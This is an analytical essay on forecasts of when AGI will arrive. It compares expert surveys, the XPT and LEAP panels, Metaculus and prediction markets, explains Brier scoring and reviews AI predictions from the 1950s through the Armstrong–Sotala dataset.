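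In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh criticized the survey's choice of respondents. Only 29 of the 170 were among the most-cited authors. People who attend AGI conferences probably expect AGI sooner than most, and they were the most willing to take part. This appears to have had a modest effect on the result, since the most-cited authors' median was ten years later than the overall median.

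Müller and Bostrom's overall median of 2040 is very close to the 2042 of AI Impacts' latest survey, but their threshold is much easier to reach, because it leaves out the hardest professions and compares machines with typical people. The similar dates therefore don't mean that expert opinion has been stable.

A newer survey found that AI researchers disagree even about whether AGI already exists. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 of them in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said that AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. Yet 52% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. About 6% thought that AI far beyond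 the best experts in a wide range of fields already existed. With so few respondents, sampling error alone could put the 22% figure off by about eight percentage points in either direction.

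## Forecasting panels, tournaments and prediction platforms

AI Impacts asks researchers for a date but cannot reward those who turn out to be right. Tournaments, standing panels and prediction websites record each person's forecasts and can score them once the outcome is known. They also include people who know less about AI than the researchers but are good at forecasting. Many of these people are superforecasters, who earned the name by answering short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics, with unusual accuracy.

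### A tournament, a panel and a website

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, few of whom specialized in AI. As Hadshar explains in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, participants worked in teams through four stages, revising their forecasts and writing down their reasons. The institute gave prizes for accuracy and for good written arguments.

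A question about 2100 can't be scored in time to reward anyone, so for long-range questions the tournament used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for correctly predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. If everyone else is trying to be accurate, the best way to predict their answers is to work out the truth. But the rule also rewards forecasters for predicting a mistake that everyone shares.

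The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new questions roughly every month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on 339 experts, including AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The institute usually publishes each group's median answer. It hopes to use the short-range questions to identify the most accurate panellists, then look at their other forecasts.

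Metaculus is open to anyone, as The Decoder notes, and its users choose which questions to answer. They earn points for accuracy and can change their forecasts at any time. For a question about a date, each user submits a probability distribution, and the site averages these, giving more weight to recent ones. The AGI question can stay open until the end of 2199, so users may not receive their points for a very long time.

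| Group and date of forecast | Threshold | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, October 2022 | "Advanced AI" | 2060 | 2035–2120 (90% interval) |
| XPT AI experts, October 2022 | "Advanced AI" | 2046 | 2029–2100 (90% interval) |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | AGI, non-physical work | 2050 | 2039–2065 (middle half) |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI, non-physical work | 2047 | |
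| Metaculus, October 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | September 2027 | September 2026 – November 2029 (middle half) |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | General AI, robotics included | November 2030 | March 2028 – October 2036 (middle half) |

Both LEAP dates depend on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute has since published results from two more waves of the panel, one on risks and one on benefits, but neither gives a new date for AGI. The LEAP dates are therefore older than METR's report on Anthropic, as is the Metaculus list.

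### Why LEAP's date is twenty years later than Metaculus's

LEAP's experts expect AGI twenty years later than Metaculus users do, even though LEAP's definition of AGI doesn't require a robot. A small part of the difference arises because the forecasts were made at different times. In March 2026, shortly before the LEAP survey, the Metaculus median was September 2032, according to a copy of the question page kept by Longterm Wiki, which still leaves a gap of about 17 years.

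LEAP's definition is harder to meet in other ways, because its AGI has to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could pass all four parts of Metaculus's question without being a good accountant, for example. The robotic part is to assemble a scale model of a car from written instructions. Two other parts are a set of exam questions and a set of programming problems, both close to what models can already do. The last is a two-hour conversation, using text, images and audio if the judges wish, in which the judges try to tell the system from a person, according to a copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* on the betting site Manifold.

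LEAP's definition of AGI also requires the system to be on sale, so a government that kept a system off the market would delay AGI by that definition even if a company had already built it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Panellists may also expect some delay between the arrival of a system that meets the definition and most of them agreeing that it does.

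But forecasters also disagree by decades when the definitions are close, as the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) shows. Its "advanced AI" had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems and quickly learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Hadshar judges this harder than Metaculus's "weakly general" AI and easier than its general AI. On 31 October 2022, Metaculus users gave medians of 2028 and 2040 for those two, so they would presumably have put advanced AI in between. The XPT's superforecasters said 2060. 80,000 Hours treats the XPT and Metaculus definitions as the same, which slightly understates the disagreement, because the superforecasters gave a later date for an easier target.

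People who choose to answer AI questions on Metaculus are probably more interested in AI than most forecasters, and that seems to affect forecasts at least as much as forecasting skill does. In January 2023, Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters who follow AI closely, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 and 63% by 2050. A few months earlier, the XPT's superforecasters had given 1% and 20.5% for the same years. The comparison is not exact, because Samotsvety's threshold was a demanding Turing test and the XPT's was the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirming that AGI exists. ChatGPT also came out between the two forecasts. Still, neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap between 1% and 31%. Samotsvety's members may have learned things about AI that the others missed, or they may have taken up the subject because they already expected AGI soon, so we can't tell from the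 gap alone who was right.

LEAP's panellists also expect much slower progress in the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them when an AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. When the survey opened, the best AI could succeed at 80% of tasks that take 1.5 hours, so that length would have to double 2.4 times to reach eight hours. If that took until 2030, each doubling would take close to two years, compared with about four months in METR's data.

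The experts expected faster growth at first. They predicted a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. To reach eight hours only in 2030, the doubling time would then have to lengthen to around three years. The experts may have expected AI progress to slow sharply after 2026, or answered the two questions without comparing them. Before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes (Naam's figure for the same model is 4 hours). Someone who expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks only in 2030 will naturally expect it to outperform professionals in every office job much later.

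The experts' views also differ widely around the panel's median forecast. Murphy and colleagues find that about half of the total variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The experts would therefore still be uncertain even if they all agreed.

### Inconsistent answers and an ambiguous question

The XPT's superforecasters gave very different answers depending on how the question was worded. After the tournament, the institute asked them how likely AGI was by 2070, defining it as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the economy as deeply. The median answer was 13%, though the same group thought advanced AI, defined by four tests, was more likely than not by 2060. The two forecasts could be consistent, since passing four tests is much easier than replacing all labour. But about 38% of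 the superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, while only 26% gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070, which is almost the same date.

Some of the answers were inconsistent. The AI experts gave a 15% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 5% chance before 2100. The second period includes the first, so its probability can't be lower. These questions came after the tournament and carried no reward, so people probably answered them quickly. Even so, forecasters who make such errors have not thought about the far future carefully enough for a difference of five or ten years between their medians to mean much.

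LEAP had a problem with the wording of its question about progress by 2030. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and predicted what share of the panel would later choose each one as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported these answers as if they were probabilities of the scenarios. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25% for rapid progress despite giving it no chance. The physicist titotal explained the error and the institute corrected its text, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

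*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* objects to the same question because it had no option for progress slower than the "slow" scenario, so anyone who expected AI to stall had to choose a scenario with considerable progress. Neither problem affects LEAP's AGI date in the same way. That forecast uses a yes-or-no test, whether a majority of the panel agrees that AGI exists, and panellists could give "before 2100" any probability they liked.

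### Metaculus since 2020

The median forecast on Metaculus's general AI question has moved by decades since the site opened it in August 2020, and not always in the same direction. These values come from the site's own pages, including *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and from copies kept elsewhere.

| Date of copy | Median | Middle half of the distribution |
|---|---|---|
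| 2020 | About 50 years away | |
| October 2022 | 2040 | |
| Some time before February 2025 | November 2031 | June 2027 – April 2042 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 – April 2038 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 – June 2045 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | |
| October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 – October 2036 |

The October 2025 value comes from the "weakly general" question, written by the user Anthony (2020). The median had moved more than three years later in the preceding eight months, and it moved back by almost as much over the following year. From February 2025 to October 2026, it went from about five years away to four. The apparent trend depends on the dates compared, because the expected wait fell sharply between 2020 and 2026 but grew during 2025.

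In 2025 the AI Futures Project also moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. Sarma and colleagues treat agreement between independent methods as strengthening the case for earlier dates, but these methods are not very independent. Metaculus users read METR's measurements and the AI Futures Project's updates, so a mistake in either could move several forecasts at once.

LEAP's panellists have changed their views less. In 2025 and again nine months later, they rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Three-quarters of these repeat respondents stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

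In early 2023, Metaculus's median forecast for the first "weakly general" AI was January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year before, as The Decoder reported. The question was still open after January 2026, so that forecast was at least somewhat too early, though probably much less wrong than 2042. By December 2024 the median had moved to December 2026, according to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and by October 2026 it had moved to September 2027. A single system has to meet every condition, including learning to explore *Montezuma's Revenge*, and AI companies have little reason to build one that does. In October 2026, more than a quarter of the forecast probability was on dates that had already passed, so some users had either not updated their forecasts or thought that a system had met the conditions without anyone confirming it.

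Metaculus also has a question about how long superintelligent AI will take to follow weakly general AI. The median is 28 months, but the middle half of forecasts ranges from about 8 months to almost ten years. Adding 28 months to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the general AI that can assemble a model car. This date is only approximate because medians don't add exactly, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Superintelligence could come first if robotics lags, but many of the users probably never compared the two answers.

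Prediction markets give a similar picture, and participants have more at stake if their short-range forecasts are wrong, although bets on Manifold are in play money. In June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which draws on Metaculus and Manifold, listed the chance of AGI as 27% before 2028, 49% before 2030, 57% before 2031 and 68% before 2035. These numbers imply that, if AGI has not yet arrived, its chance of arriving in a given year is about 16% from 2028 through 2030 and about 7% from 2031 through 2034. Forecasters expect roughly this pattern if growth in computing power and spending slows around 2030. But the list doesn't define AGI, and the bets for different years are separate, so part of the pattern could come from different people betting on each year.

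### Scoring a forecast with the Brier score

The usual way to score a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete certainty in the wrong answer scores 1. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The XPT included a question on when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% probability, and AI experts had given it 8.6%.

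| Forecast | Score given what happened | Score if AI had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| AI experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| A guess of 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Both groups did much worse than someone who had guessed. But a single result can't show that a forecaster is bad. If someone's 2.3% forecasts are well judged, about one in 43 of those events will happen. Forecasters therefore average the score over many questions.

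The Brier score also rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. If she says 10% to sound sceptical, or 50% to sound open-minded, her expected score worsens to 0.25. The score distinguishes less well between small probabilities. The experts gave the gold medal nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but their score is only 12% better.

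### How the groups did on AI questions

The institute has compared the forecasts with the results for four of the tournament's AI questions. One was about the Olympiad, and the other three were about the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts).

| Question | Superforecasters' probability for what happened | AI experts' probability |
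|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four questions were independent, the actual results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But better language models raised all four results together, so the questions are far from independent, and the table is closer to one large surprise than to four.

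The experts may also have done better partly because they expected faster progress in general. The same report covers green technology, where progress was slower than both groups expected and the experts were further off. They predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

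Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than extending the trend. This supports using trends to forecast a few years ahead. It gives less support to extending a trend until AI surpasses the best experts, because many of the 38 questions were about things that change slowly or rarely happen. The institute also found no consistent link between short-range accuracy and people's views on the risk of catastrophe this century, so the short-range results are little help in choosing between those views.

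LEAP's early results look similar. Late in 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI's score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert "is substantially underestimating the progress" of the best systems.

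That conclusion is probably right, but this example supports it less than it seems to. The test had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the forecast for 2026 was about three problems too low. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, and only two of the five that GPT-5.2 solved were new for an AI. METR's time horizons are better evidence, because Mythos came close to the panel's year-end forecast with more than seven months left in the year.

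Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also finds that superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, in a survey of forecasts for 2025, the combined answer was about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue.

If LEAP's experts are too pessimistic about the next few years, 2050 is probably too late, but nobody can calculate the right correction from a handful of benchmarks. Forecasters can also underestimate AI's test scores and still be right that those scores are a poor guide to how well it does real work. The XPT's next large set of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and AI experts 9%.

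### Economists, AI company staff and growth to 2030

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed five groups for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. According to *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the groups were made up of 69 academic economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The figures for AI company staff therefore rest on very few people.

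Participants gave probabilities for three levels of AI ability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. The abilities have to be as cheap and reliable as human work, but they don't have to be in use. The rapid scenario is close to both parts of the two-part claim coming true by 2030, although it requires only most tasks, not every task.

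The average economist gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined chance of 61.4%. AI specialists and the public thought rapid progress somewhat more likely than the others did, and superforecasters leaned towards slow progress. Disagreement within each group was larger than the differences between groups.

Yet the median member of every group expected the American economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, against 2.0% in typical medium-range official and private forecasts. Even in the rapid scenario, economists predicted that growth would be 3.5% a year by 2050 and that the share of adults in the labour force would fall from 62% to 55%. About half of that fall, equivalent to some 10 million jobs, would be due to AI. AI company staff were the only group to expect growth above 4% in that scenario.

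Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will exist. To explain their growth forecasts, the economists pointed to slow adoption, an ageing population, infrastructure shortages and the decades that earlier technologies took to affect growth. An economist who forecasts 2.5% growth may therefore still expect extremely capable AI by 2030, so a forecast of ordinary growth is poor evidence against an early date for the technology.

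## Predictions of human-level AI from the 1950s to 2020

Most of the forecasts described so far are too recent to judge by their outcomes. But researchers have been publishing dates for machines as intelligent as people since the 1950s, and most of the early deadlines have passed without such a machine. Critics often cite those failures as a reason to doubt any new date. Whether that is fair depends on what the early forecasters claimed, why they believed it and how typical they were.

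### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time in a five-minute typed conversation. He was roughly 25 years too early. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of such conversations.

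Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, set much shorter deadlines. In a November 1957 talk, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), they made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

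Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of Simon and Newell's reasoning. They distinguished well-structured problems, which a known procedure can solve, from ill-structured ones, such as drafting a sick-leave policy. Most of an executive's decisions are ill-structured, and computers had made little progress on them. But Simon and Newell had helped write a program that found proofs using heuristics, or rules of thumb for narrowing a search. Other programs played fairly good draughts and designed small electric motors. They concluded from these examples that computers could also have intuition and insight, but warned that successful examples were "still very few".

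The chess prediction took 40 years to come true instead of ten. The theorem took about as long, if the Robbins conjecture counts, a problem in algebra from the 1930s that a program solved in 1996. Whether the music prediction came true depends on the critic. The psychology prediction could hardly have turned out false in Conversable Economist's version, which also allows theories in the form of "qualitative statements". Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote a longer version, in which those statements have to be about computer programs. Most psychological theories never took that form. Yet Simon maintained in 1994 that every prediction except the chess one had come true, according to the economist Richard Langlois in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002).

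Some people objected at the time, including the mathematician Richard Bellman, whose *Letter to the Editor* of the journal opens by advising would-be prophets never to make negative predictions. In their reply, also a *Letter to the Editor* (1958), Simon and Newell summed up his view of their predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

### Simon's two dates from 1960

Simon's best-known prediction is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when his book *The shape of automation for men and management* was published. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traces the sentence to 1960.

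Simon made an early version of the two-part claim in his 1960 essay. According to Langlois, he wrote that it would be surprising if computers did not match the brain's problem-solving within a decade, but that "the eyes, the hands, and the legs" were much further off. Together with the twenty-year prediction, this implies that computers would be able to do mental work by 1970 and all work by 1980. Simon seems to have been right about the order, but both dates were decades too early.

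Simon did not expect mass unemployment. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but only a hundred times faster than stenographers, he argued, companies will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. He expected people to keep jobs in rough physical surroundings and in face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI. But Simon's argument about jobs holds even if machines are better than people at everything, so it doesn't weaken his claim about what machines would be able to do.

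### Good and Minsky

The mathematician I. J. Good expected very rapid progress once machines reached a certain level, because a good enough machine could design a better one. This would start an "explosion" and solve the remaining problems of science. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 13 and 30 years. He was assuming that it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 his guess was 1978. He reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors had human form for only a million of them. He concluded that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that a machine with a baby's intelligence would then probably be possible at many times the cost.

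By 1970 Good had moved his date to 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had slipped by 15 years in 11, so by his own estimate the goal was four years further away than when he started. His argument about feedback, which current models of automated research still use, was separate from his dates and did not predict when the first sufficiently good machine would arrive.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961, at age 33, that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. This had not happened when he died in 2016. In 1967 he was more confident, writing that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, but Minsky thought the 704 might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory.

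The most extreme quotation attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, able to read Shakespeare and grease a car, was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying this. Muehlhauser has good reason to distrust the article, which also misspelled the name of the robot it was about, exaggerated what the robot could do and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

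### How typical the optimists were

Muehlhauser read the early predictions in context and concluded that optimism about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. Some prominent researchers were cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from any that existed then. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique that Muehlhauser considers largely correct. Muehlhauser thinks that if he had studied the question for 40 hours at the time, he would have sided with the sceptics, though he admits it's hard to be sure with hindsight.

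The first known survey supports him only in part. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled 67 computer scientists about when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50 years. The typical respondent was more cautious than Simon or Minsky. But the 50 years ended in 2022, so the more than half who expected it by then were still too optimistic.

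Researchers became warier during the 1970s. Muehlhauser knows of only three predictions published between 1971 and 1992 that gave a date for human-level AI, which undermines the common joke that experts have always said AI is 20 years away. The AI boom of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task. One of them saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by configuring orders.

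Japan's Fifth Generation project, announced in 1981, was a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason and converse. When it ended in 1992, it had produced specialized parallel computers but nothing close to human intelligence. Senior American researchers publicly warned against inflated expectations during the 1980s AI boom, and they introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, before the crash it now describes.

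According to *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 41% of 123 participants at a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary said machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Another 41% said machines never would.

### Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil

Muehlhauser found three forecasts from 1971 to 1992 that gave a date for human-level AI. All three extended the growth of computing power until it matched the brain's. Two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* he estimated that a brain does the equivalent of about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. Both milestones came early. Virginia Tech built a supercomputer that fast for about $5 million in 2003, and graphics cards under $1,000 matched it by 2017. Neither could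 think like a person, so even a correct hardware forecast is little help in predicting when the software will exist. By the late 1990s Moravec expected robots to match human intelligence around 2040.

In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. He relied on hardware trends, though he allowed that the intelligence might come from networks or enhanced humans rather than a single machine. The 30 years ended in 2023, but he had added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

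Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, has been the most persistent of this group. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, quote his "key (and consistent)" prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. The test covers conversation, not physical work or superhuman ability. Judges in the five-minute experiments of 2025 failed to spot the machine, but Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet on a much stricter version with two-hour interviews. On current trends his date looks reasonable, and a machine may even pass sooner.

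The predictions behind Kurzweil's date were less accurate. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by about 2019, at 20 million billion operations a second. In 2019, computers at that price were at least a hundred times too slow. He also expected much of the software to come from studying the brain, whereas language models learned mainly from text. If he wins his bet on 2029, he will deserve credit for the year, but that won't show that his method works in general.

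Kurzweil's reputation for accuracy rests largely on his own grading. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, or 86% together. Stuart Armstrong later had volunteers grade the predictions in the 1999 book. They judged only about half of those for 2009 to be true or mostly true, and most of those for 2019 to be false. The prediction that people would create most text by dictation in 2009 was plainly wrong, and others were vague enough for honest graders to disagree. Many were about portable devices and displays, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence about human-level AI. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the same book as one of five case studies.

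| Forecaster and year | Claim | Deadline | Physical work? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Computer passes for human 30% of the time in five minutes | About 2000 | No | About 25 years late |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer is world chess champion | 1967 | No | Computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960 | Computers match the brain's problem-solving | 1970 | No | Failed |
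| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can | 1980 | Yes | Failed |
| Good, 1962 | Machines design better machines and take over science | 1978 | No | Failed |
| Minsky, 1967 | Few areas of intellect remain beyond machines | One generation, so roughly the 1990s | No | Failed |
| Fifth Generation, 1981 | Intelligent computers | 1991 | No | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | No | Failed, with an outer limit of 2030 |
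| Moravec, late 1990s | Robots match human intelligence | About 2040 | Yes | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | No | Open |

### Armstrong and Sotala's dataset

A list of famous predictions is a poor sample because people remember the bold ones, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute, commissioned two researchers to search the literature more systematically. They found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year the forecaster gave with 50% probability. He made no adjustment for predictions about AI somewhat below or above human level.

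Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) put the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of 33 predictions by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage over non-experts, and that newer predictions probably had the same biases as the failed ones.

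Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) points out that their public spreadsheet has no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column recording how each person reached a date, in which "expert authority" was one of eight options. An AI researcher who gave a detailed argument would therefore have counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was wrong, and Armstrong recalculated the figures for four types of forecaster.

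AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* also removes duplicates, survey results, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years and entries that weren't about general AI. It adds some predictions that the search had missed, for a total of 65. The last column below uses this revised set and the earliest year by which each forecaster implied that AI would more likely than not exist.

| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead | Median year, predictions since 2000 |
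|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups clearly differ, although some contain only a handful of people. AGI researchers gave dates 18 years earlier than other AI researchers, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. Except among "others", predictions still cluster a couple of decades ahead, though less strongly. Some of this clustering may come from the method of taking midpoints, which records "within 40 years" as a prediction of 20 years even though the speaker might have meant 40 as a deadline. The similarity between failed predictions and the rest is also weaker evidence against the rest than it seems, because only predictions with fairly close dates could have failed by 2012.

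Armstrong and Sotala's most robust finding, which does not depend on these comparisons, is that experts' predicted dates often differed by 50 years, so most of them must be badly wrong no matter when human-level AI arrives.

AI Impacts found that the six earliest predictions, all from before 1980, were unusually optimistic. Each expected human-level AI in less than 30 years, the median for all the predictions, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. Later predictions typically put human-level AI about the same number of years away, regardless of when they were made. People who volunteered a date in public tended to give one about a decade earlier than similar people answering surveys, probably because surprising views are more likely to get published.

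The sample is also narrow. According to Muehlhauser, 46 of the 65 predictions come from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. One of Kruel's interviewees was Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2028. His forecast was far from the consensus at the time, and it is earlier than many current forecasts.

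### Whether forecasters place AI within their own lifetimes

A popular explanation for early dates is that forecasters hope advanced AI will save them from death. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, gave the name "Maes-Garreau law" to the related claim that people predict AI will arrive around the end of their own lives. Two of the best-known forecasters fit this pattern well. Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029, and Vinge was 79 when his 30-year forecast period ended, a few months before he died.

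The wider data do not fit the law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these put AI within five years of the expected death. If the law held, older people would also predict shorter waits. For example, someone who expects to live to 80 would predict a wait of 50 years at age 30 and ten years at age 70. But AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (r = −0.017).

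The Maes-Garreau law holds that people tend to predict AI will arrive shortly before they would otherwise die. Many forecasters did expect to live to see AI, but so would anyone who predicts it in 20 years at age 40, whether or not they hope it will save them. Simon and Good would have been in their early sixties at the dates they predicted, which is too young for the law to explain their forecasts.

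### What failed dates imply for a new forecast

The failed predictions up to 2020 are evidence about the forecasters' methods, but not about whether human-level AI is more likely to arrive in 2030 or 2130, because they would have failed in either case. They are therefore a poor basis for calculating the odds of the next prediction. A standard rule of thumb would give it a one-in-17 chance, or about 6%, after 15 failures in 15 attempts, but it would give the same figure whichever date was correct.

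In 1957 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would soon be the world chess champion, but they were reasoning from programs that knew little more than the rules, and they were 30 years too early. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil extrapolated from the steady rise in chess programs' ratings and correctly predicted that they would beat the best humans by 2000. Recent forecasts are more like Kurzweil's because they use years of measurements, so Simon's error alone is not a good reason to reject them.

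Still, a chess rating measures exactly the ability Kurzweil was forecasting. The early researchers went wrong when they generalized from theorems and board games to everything else, and current forecasters do the same whenever they infer from software benchmarks that AI will soon surpass experts at ill-structured work.

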